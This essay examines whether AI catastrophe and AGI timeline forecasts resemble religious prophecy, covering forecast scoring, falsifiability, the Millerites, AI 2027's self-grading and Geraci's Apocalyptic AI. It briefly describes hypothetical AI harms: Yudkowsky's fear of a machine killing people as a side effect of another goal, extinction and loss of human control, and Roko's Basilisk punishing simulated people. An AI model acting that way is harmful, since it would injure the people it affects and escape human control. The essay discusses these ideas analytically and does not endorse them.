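A forecast that something will certainly happen by a given year is refuted if the year passes without it, but a probabilistic forecast loses support more slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't already arrived, and another gives it 1%. The probability of ten years without it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, on the first forecast, so that outcome would be no great surprise. On the second forecast it is about 90%. Ten such years would therefore be evidence for the second forecaster, with a Bayes factor of about 2.6. The last column of the table assumes we initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right.

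| Years without transformative AI | Probability if the chance is 10% a year | Probability if the chance is 1% a year | Remaining confidence in 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 28% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 13% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% | 5% |

Throughout those thirty years, the forecaster who says 10% would expect transformative AI to be, on average, ten years away. To a listener, this would sound just like a preacher who keeps postponing the end. To tell whether the forecaster is wrong, one has to keep the original forecast and compare it with a rival's.

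Karnofsky's forecast would be hard to refute in this way. His overall estimate gave a 50% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2060, and the method that used only the age of the field and the investment in it gave an 87% chance. If it hasn't arrived by then, after 39 years of waiting, the Bayes factor against him would be only about 1.7. An arrival between 2036 and 2060 would favour him more strongly, by a factor of 8, because he gave it a 40% chance and the other method gave it only 5%.

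### Scoring many forecasts

Waiting for one event is slow, so people who study forecasting prefer to score many predictions together. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. One who always says 50% scores 0.25.

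A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone doesn't require much skill. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200. Somebody who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, when it rains 45 times, and 10% on the other 150, when it rains 15 times. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.09 because she can partly tell wet days from dry ones.

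Neither measure works well for a single event. Nobody can calculate calibration from one outcome, and a forecaster who correctly gives an event a 10% chance will still get a very poor score one time in ten. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI, about 3% from experts and 0.4% from superforecasters, are an extreme example, since nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. If humanity survives, both groups will have excellent scores, and the superforecasters will have given survival a probability only 1.03 times as high as the experts did.

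Forecasts are also hard to score when people disagree about what they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the field use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. If people lost control of society to AI but survived, two forecasters who had both said 20% could disagree about whether the event had happened.

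Forecasters can remedy this by predicting what should happen on the way. If a forecaster publishes fifty such predictions, each with a probability and a clear test, other people can score them within a few years. The tournament included one, on whether AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In April 2025, *AI 2027* forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, by the middle of that year. It also described AI that could do all the coding of the best engineers by March 2027.

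A scenario is harder to score than a list of probabilities, because each event is only one of many things that might happen. The forecasters who wrote the 2027 scenario have since said they expected powerful AI later than 2027 even when they published, and they now expect it slightly later still. The blogger internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains that such forecasters "just move the timeline". Forecasters should revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but their old estimates must stay on the record and count towards their score.

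Even many correct intermediate predictions would not establish the final one. Snow correctly predicted that China would soon have a nuclear bomb, but he was wrong that bombs would go off. Intermediate predictions help most when people who disagree about the final outcome also disagree about the steps before it. If optimists and pessimists both expect AI to get better at coding, better coding will not settle their disagreement.

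### The falsifiability objection

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, CNN asked how exactly AI would kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the question exposed a weakness. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said in the CNN report, which Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She was applying Popper's test, which requires a scientific claim to rule something out.

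The report compared these warnings with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can judge how far off that is by asking whether his company has a lander or a working vehicle for the journey. Soares thought such details didn't matter for AI, because a system that had improved itself far enough would find methods humans can't imagine. This isn't absurd, since a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the moves. But the beginner knows that grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, and nobody has seen a superintelligent AI compete with humanity.

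Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, called such appeals "handwaving". He pointed out that making a deadly virus takes the right parts in the right order at the right temperature, and that chemical weapons are rare even though blueprints are online. He wanted a chain of physical evidence before governments made policy. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly criticises Yudkowsky and Soares's book for offering no theory that data could refute. Mechanize is an AI company, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair where the book relies on allegory.

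A forecast that something "could" happen is also hard to prove wrong. Coxon said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If everyone is alive in 2031, he won't have been wrong. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, which is also compatible with survival. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026), a physicist warns against repeating such a possibility as if it were a date. He thinks a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would change it.

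A claim that can't be refuted may still be true. Sceptics have the same difficulty, since they can't prove by 2031 that people will always be able to correct their mistakes with AI. But if a claim fits every possible observation equally well, each observation has a Bayes factor of 1 and so gives the claim no support. A believer who says that slow progress in AI wouldn't be evidence against the claim therefore can't use fast progress as evidence for it.

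A claim about extinction can sometimes be tested without risking extinction. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* reports that in 1942 scientists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that they could not. They knew enough physics to check the danger before anyone exploded a bomb. Nobody has a comparable theory of how very capable AI would behave, so people have to check the argument for an AI catastrophe in pieces. El Louadi rejects that argument, but he too treats parts of it as testable when he compares each step with what happened between 2023 and 2025.

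### What nobody alive can check

Khlaaf's objection therefore applies much more to some parts of the pivotality claim than to others. People can find out within years whether AI capabilities keep growing and whether AI research reaches the self-sustaining threshold that Cunningham and colleagues named. It is much harder to learn in advance whether people could correct a system far more capable than themselves.

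Permanence is the hardest part to test. Suppose that in 2040 a government used AI to entrench its rule forever. People in 2100 could confirm that it had lasted sixty years, but this would be weak evidence about the next thousand. The Soviet Union had lasted nearly sixty years by 1980, and it dissolved eleven years later. Even if the government's rule really were permanent, people could only ever observe the years that had already passed.

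Evidence against permanence could come sooner. The claim that the first generation with AI far more capable than people had settled everything would become steadily less believable if each of several later generations changed how it used AI and undid some of what the previous one had done. Defenders could make the claim easier to test by saying now which changes they expect to be irreversible and how soon after such AI arrives they expect them.

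## What happens when the predictions miss?

Tens of thousands of Americans expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. He did not come, and historians call the day the Great Disappointment. Two earlier dates had already failed that year. The period Miller himself predicted had ended on 21 March, and some of his followers had then hoped for 18 April. Samuel Snow's calculation of the October date revived the movement over the summer.

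Miller admitted his mistake more than once. In May 1844 he wrote, "I confess my error, and acknowledge my disappointment." In 1845, when some followers claimed that something had happened in October 1844 after all, he answered that "to contend that we were not mistaken, is dishonest". But he still believed that Christ would come soon, and he held that belief until he died in 1849.

Many followers left. Some went back to their old churches, some joined the Shakers, and others went on setting dates. Hiram Edson, a farmer in New York State, reportedly concluded the morning after that the Millerites had the right date but the wrong event. He believed that the sanctuary in the Book of Daniel was in heaven, and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work there on 22 October. O. R. L. Crosier helped turn this idea into a doctrine. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, founded in 1863, still teaches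 it and has more than 20 million members.

Edson kept Miller's arithmetic but said the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. The church also gave up fixed dates and almost all other testable claims. But in 1856 its prophet, Ellen White, reported an angel's promise that some of the people at a conference would live to see Jesus return, and everyone who was there has since died.

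### The flying saucer study

Most people's idea of how believers react to failure comes from a different case. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

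The psychologists expected that believers who had given up a lot for their belief and had one another's support would respond to a failed prediction by trying harder to convert others. To test this, they joined the group with several paid observers, posing as believers. They reported that the group had done little recruiting before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a new message saying that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been avoiding reporters now phoned the newspapers. A year later Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, about the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs and what people do to reduce it.

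Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. He used newly unsealed notes from Festinger's papers, which show that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Since April, Martin's aliens had been telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a university physician and her leading follower, got his letters about the prophecy into a UFO magazine and lost his job for promoting her teachings too aggressively. The book also counted similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots, and the book treats this as a sign of how little recruiting she did. It presents her hour-and-a-half lecture to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of her recruiting technique.

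The observers also helped cause the events they were studying. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual rank. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. She wrote the message saying the flood had been called off only after he came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Another observer faked messages from aliens.

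The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which neither defend nor describe the flood prediction. Kelly calls this recanting, although Martin's remark sounds as much like a revision of her prediction as an admission that it was wrong.

Kelly's case is strongest on the recruiting and the interference, because the evidence comes from the researchers' own notes. It is weaker on what people privately believed. He found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted, and he infers from their silence about the prophecy that they dropped it. He also accepts that members held on to the new message for a few days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space. These three seem to have abandoned the prediction but kept the outlook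 that produced it, as Miller did.

Later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses also did not find the burst of successful preaching that the book describes. Kelly adds that scholars have probably overestimated how often movements survive a failed prophecy, because a group that has dissolved is harder to study than one that still holds services; the Adventists, for example, are famous partly because they lasted.

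### Simon, Good and Vinge

AI researchers have missed dates too. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they could do very little of it. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century either, but he had called it only more probable than not, so his failed prediction is less damaging than Simon's.

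Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. But he also said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and this wider forecast is still open.

Of the three, Simon's case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI forecasts are unlike prophecies. He was a leading expert, he claimed no revelation, and he had a theory of how machines could think. In the late 1950s, he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty. The prediction was badly wrong about the date but right about the event, whereas no predicted Second Coming has yet occurred.

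### Dates that fall within a lifetime

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to expect the technology around the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau noticed something similar. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law. It holds that people expect a technology they long for to arrive at the latest date when they could still be alive to enjoy it. If AI forecasters choose their dates this way, we can learn very little about AI from those dates, because they reflect the forecasters' hopes.

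The systematic evidence is against the Maes–Garreau law, although the three famous predictions fit it rather well. Simon turned 69 in 1985, Good turned 84 in 2000, and Vinge would have turned 86 in 2030, but three such cases are easy to find. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950 and found no tendency for the predicted date to coincide with the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. The law also implies that older people should expect a shorter wait, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between predictors' ages and how many years they expected to wait.

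Armstrong and Sotala also found that more than a third of the predictors put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that far off still interest an audience, but few people will remember to check them.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that their dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. They had misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, and they agreed with her correction. People still wrongly cite the result against AI forecasters.

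### AI 2027 marks its own work

Recent forecasters have often chosen dates so close that they will have to face the result. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. The forecasters had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. A randomised trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, and the forecasters lowered their estimate of the starting point. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, but its market value fell short.

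There is much to admire in how the graders handled this. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% with the median, but too many of them concerned computing power, so the graders averaged by category and published the lower figure. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared in 2025. Progress on coding tasks almost exactly matched what their model had implied, but it was only two-thirds as fast as the graph showed.

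By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the big miss on SWE-bench. It conceded that the section on mid-2026 was "more of a miss". In the scenario, the Chinese government has by then brought together the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority, but nothing like that seems to have happened.

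Forecasters who grade themselves choose the questions and averages, and they have the most to lose from a poor score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has also graded its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. Those figures are weak evidence of skill without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

The AI 2027 group has also invited comparison with other people's forecasts by working with the AI Digest and Epoch AI on a survey of predictions for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. The respondents, who followed AI closely, expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. But they predicted only about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

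### Later, then earlier

The group's forecasts of powerful AI moved later, then earlier again. The table shows the median date given by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. His 2025 forecasts come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2027 |
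| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The rows are hard to compare because they track different milestones. The group defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. An automated coder, which is easier to achieve, exists when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo's timeline therefore lengthened even more during 2025 than the dates suggest, because by the start of 2026 he expected the easier milestone around when he had earlier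 expected the harder one.

Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, also moved his date for AGI, from 2031 to 2033, in July 2025 after the group corrected its model. A pseudonymous critic had found mistakes in the model, and the group had paid him a $500 bounty while insisting that its core conclusions stood.

The forecasts reversed direction in 2026, and the predicted dates moved closer. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that AI had improved at programming faster than expected, and that METR's time horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. The dates moved closer again in November because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put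 the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues admit that this took them by surprise. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The error could be in the model or in the measurement, and they mostly blame the model. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI published richer data of its own a week after their update, and it found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar metric, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two companies may really differ,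 but it is early to move a forecast by a year or more based on evidence from one of them.

Other forecasters have been moving in different directions:

- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024. By July 2026 it had slipped to October 2032.
- AI researchers moved the other way. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060. A year later it was 2047.
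- A panel of experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 in 2026, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The 2050 date uses a demanding definition of AGI, and an expert can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about 2050. Even so, people on both sides of the argument have made public mistakes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best model's time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, because a new model had already reached half that length (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). She had given the time horizon only a one-in-five chance of exceeding the latest figure, about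 a working week, so her median was too low, but her range has held up reasonably well.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has revised his forecasts of AI progress in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. Later, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reported that he had underestimated AI. He had expected it to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's if the results were easy to check, but the real factor seemed to be about 20. He still underestimated what came next. Zvi points out that he had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

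### Comparing the two records

Admitting a miss does little to distinguish AI forecasters from failed prophets. Miller admitted his error as plainly as Kokotajlo or Cotra has. If Kelly is right about Martin's group, stubborn denial is also less typical of failed prophets than psychology students have learned for seventy years. But AI forecasters, unlike the Millerites, publish lists of separate predictions and grade each one, so readers can see which part of the reasoning went wrong.

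AI forecasters have also changed their methods, whereas Edson kept Miller's calculation and changed the event he assigned to the date. Until 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of an automated coder from METR's time horizons. Nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need, so in August the project added two other methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence.

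He should probably have taken less comfort from the agreement between the three methods, since Miller's calculations agreed with one another too. The same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods, and they conceded that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Within three months they had changed their forecasts drastically anyway.

Revisions in both directions are better evidence that people are responding to the world. There is a simple reason to expect them from a careful forecaster:

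probability now = chance of good news × probability after it + chance of bad news × probability after it

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will replace human researchers by 2029, and thinks next year's evidence is equally likely to be encouraging or disappointing. If disappointing evidence would lower the estimate to 20%, encouraging evidence must raise it to 60%, because the two possible estimates must average 40%. A forecaster who already knows whether the next revision will be up or down should make it now.

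The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date. A median date can move later in an uneventful year without anyone having made a mistake, so the delays of 2025 don't by themselves show bad forecasting. A prophet whose date has passed can only move it later or give it up, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier when the evidence seemed to call for it, and then had to explain why. But a forecast that moves from 2027 to the end of 2029 and back within two years was never very precise, and its next large revision could be in either direction.

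Outsiders also checked the prophets' predictions. Newspapers mocked Miller and Martin, and anyone could see that the world had not ended. With AI, outsiders can check predictions about the intermediate steps. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which Miller's critics could hardly have done for the Second Coming. Naam thinks the AI 2027 forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work, but he still calls some of the forecasters' predictions stunningly accurate.

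The two records differ more clearly in the direction of their errors than in how people behaved about them. People who predicted the end of the world all expected it too soon. Simon and Good made that mistake about AI, and *AI 2027* made it about software benchmarks. But the experts who doubted that AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025 predicted slower progress than occurred, and so did Cotra in January and the AI Futures model in August, if METR's measurement is right. Errors in both directions are what one would expect when people try to estimate the timing of something real. These errors are evidence about how fast AI is improving, though, and nobody has yet scored a prediction about whether it makes this age decisive.

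### When a miss leaves the conclusion alone

AI advocates most resemble Miller when they keep their conclusion after a date fails. In 2025 the AI 2027 forecasters moved their dates a year or two later but kept saying that superhuman AI could bring disaster and that governments should prepare.

Moving the date is often reasonable. Someone who expects a dangerous machine in 2027, and then in 2030, may have had good grounds for fear all along and poor information about timing. If the argument for danger never used the date as a premise, a missed date doesn't weaken it. Newell and Simon's chess prediction failed in 1968, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no computer would ever beat the champion.

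In some cases, the date matters to the conclusion. When a forecast follows from a theory, a miss is evidence against the theory. Simon expected machines to do all human work by 1985 partly because he thought researchers already understood the essentials of thinking, and the failure showed that they did not. The date also matters to what people should do. Lifland and colleagues write that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or slow down. If 2027 passes without one, that argument for urgency will be much weaker, and they should say so as prominently as they made the forecast.

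In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the people now shortening their timelines should have done so months ago, but he adds that "past predictive failures are not what is important" and that what matters is what happens next. He has a point about deciding how to prepare, and he sensibly rejects any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027 or only if they don't. But readers can't observe the future, so they have to decide which forecasters to trust, and past failures are among the few pieces of evidence they have.

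Conditions can also protect a forecast from being proved wrong. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which sensibly separates a question about technology from one about politics. But OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and shelved a model, so if powerful AI doesn't arrive on time, someone could say that caution delayed it. Martin's followers similarly said that their own goodness had prevented the flood, though outsiders can at least confirm and date a pause in training. The forecasters could remove most of the doubt by saying now how long a pause, and at how many companies, would excuse a miss of a given length.

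A well-known prediction that will soon be tested is Anthropic's, which told the US government in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant, among other things, systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes the prediction as imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions. The post makes the prediction testable and explains why it will probably fail. Claude's recent work in mathematics makes that conclusion less certain, but mathematics is only part of what Anthropic described. Anthropic could make the result easier to judge by publishing, before the date passes, the tests it would accept as showing that it was wrong.

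## Does talk about AI follow the patterns of religious end-time belief?

Some scholars think AI forecasters resemble religious prophets in much more than how they handle missed dates. Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, has made the fullest case for this. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) argued that popular science books on robots and AI had merged apocalyptic religion with scientific research, giving old religious hopes the authority of science. He developed the argument in a 2010 book of the same name, for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life.

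### What Geraci compared

An apocalypse was originally a text that revealed God's plan for the end of the world. Geraci used Jewish and Christian examples from the second century BC to the first century AD, including 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He compared them mainly with four modern books: *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) calls these four books the principal texts of the movement.

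The ancient writers saw a world divided between good and evil, and felt alienated from it because evil seemed to be winning. In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil instead divide the world between mind and body, and feel alienated because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec thought the worst thing about a person's death was the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

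The ancient writers also expected God to replace this world with a perfect one, where the faithful would live forever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution and technology to do this. They predict that people will copy their minds into machines, living first in robot bodies and later in virtual ones. People will also simulate the dead so exactly that the copies will, in their view, be as good as the originals. They expect machine minds to then spread through space and turn the universe into a thinking computer.

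Talk about AI closely follows the patterns of religious end-time belief, and Kurzweil invited the comparison by calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion. The two differ more over the body. In an excerpt from a later book, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, Geraci notes that most apocalyptic believers objected to sinful bodies, not to having a body at all. Moravec and Kurzweil, by contrast, expect people to give up physical bodies eventually.

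Geraci also makes the stronger claim that the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic tradition. His main comparison is with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci concludes that a country's religions shape what its people expect of machines. But Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. He found the match between the tradition and these hopes afterwards, which makes it weaker evidence that one caused the other.

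### Fieldwork and polemic

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people who hold such beliefs. In 2016 she attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. About 60 people, mostly young white men, discussed how technology might end suffering and death. Singler thought their search for one ultimate rule of ethics sounded like religious talk about God, but when she said so in a discussion group, people strongly denied it. She also followed LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and found both philosophical argument and despair about AI there. She thinks both the hope and the despair come from anxiety about the present.

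*The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Singler and Watts, 2024) suggests that AI can be viewed as a millenarian project because its goal, a machine as intelligent as a person, always seems to lie in the future. Practical fusion power also always seems to lie in the future, so this is weak evidence that the AI project is religious.

Singler and Geraci mainly describe what people believe and do. Geraci isn't entirely neutral, though, since he calls this strand of transhumanism an "authentic fake". The phrase comes from the historian David Chidester and means a fraudulent practice that still gives people meaning and a community, as a religion does.

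Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements they oppose: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They coined it while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In the paper presented on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics and comes with a promise of utopia. They focus mainly on who gains power and who suffers harm, so the religious comparison is only part of their case.

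In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label “TESCREAL” is informative. It covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it, so it is a poor guide to what any of them expects.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, also attacks what he calls the "ideology of technological salvation" in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, summarizes this ideology as the belief that people need only align AI and avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest. In an interview published by Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Becker said that people who hold this belief "have invented a new religion that harkens back to old ones", but he added that he was no scholar of religion and knew mostly about Christianity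 and, to a lesser extent, Judaism. He is better placed to judge the physics of space colonies than to say what makes something a religion. He does regard Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as sincere.

### Six features

Geraci's four elements come from writers who look forward to the machine future. Most people who now warn about AI want to prevent a disaster, so any comparison has to treat the two groups separately. The table does this for six features people often mention when comparing AI talk with end-time belief.

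| Feature | Optimists | Those who fear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The change is near | Yes | Often |
| It transforms everything | Yes | Yes, if they mean extinction |
| It brings salvation or ruin | Mostly salvation | Both for some, only ruin for others |
| A superior being decides the outcome | Partly | Yes |
| Only a minority understands | Yes | Less than it used to |
| People must change their lives now | Some say so | Yes |

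**Nearness.** In 2005 Kurzweil expected the Singularity within a few decades, and Kokotajlo now expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027. But Karnofsky thought transformative AI might not arrive this century, and many researchers who fear extinction give no date at all.

**Totality.** Moravec's thinking universe would be as complete a transformation as any in Revelation. Human extinction would be total for humanity, though not for the universe. Other forecasts describe large but partial changes. Farrell reports that Amodei expects AI to cure most cancers and double the human lifespan, which would leave people recognisably human.

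Yudkowsky best fits the religious pattern of salvation or ruin. Farrell reports that Yudkowsky and his peers expect a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong. Moravec saw much less danger, and thought antisocial software would sell poorly and go out of production. Yudkowsky does expect everyone to share one outcome, whether or not they believed him, while in Christian belief the same event saves some people and condemns others.

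Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect machines far more intelligent than people. Kurzweil thinks people will merge with them, so the godlike beings will partly be us. Yudkowsky fears a machine that would kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Unlike God in Revelation, neither machine would judge people's conduct.

The closest thing to a judging machine is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. He argued that a future superintelligence might torment simulated copies of people as punishment for knowing it was possible but not helping to create it. The idea badly frightened some readers and reminded others of hearing about hell in Sunday school. But Yudkowsky condemned the post and banned discussion of it, so it hardly counts as the forum's doctrine.

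Becker says these people claim to have "the inside track on the truth". That fairly described a few hundred people on internet forums in 2010, but it is less accurate now that tens of thousands have signed statements about AI. Any specialist field also contains a minority who know more than the public.

**Changing one's life.** Kurzweil has advised people to look after their health so that they live long enough for technology to make them immortal. People who fear catastrophe have changed careers and given up jobs. Many effective altruists pledge to give away a tenth of their income, which Singler compares to a religious tithe. However, the pledge is to support whichever charities do the most good, and many who take it give to global health.

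The campaign against nuclear weapons had most of these features too. C. P. Snow expected bombs to go off within ten years, campaigners feared the end of civilisation, and scientists knew things the public did not and urged people to act at once. The campaign lacked a superior being and a promise of paradise, so those two features are the best evidence of a religious pattern in talk about AI. The promise of paradise comes mainly from AI optimists.

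### Where the pattern breaks down

Geraci's definition of "apocalyptic" excludes many people who fear AI. He writes that apocalyptic believers are "fundamentally optimistic" because they expect a better world to follow this one. He prefers the word "eschatological" for Hollywood films in which the world simply ends. Two scholars writing for The Conversation make a similar distinction, noting that in ordinary secular use an apocalypse is "something to avoid, not something to await".

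People who fear an AI catastrophe also expect no rescue. Miller's followers expected to go to heaven, but if Hinton is right about extinction, he and his family will die with everyone else.

Advocates also disagree openly about how likely the disaster is, and Soares criticised the July 2026 letter for hiding this. The Millerites argued too, but mostly about when Christ would come and what the Bible meant. An advocate who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance thinks it probably won't happen, whereas someone who thought the Second Coming that unlikely would hardly have counted as a Millerite.

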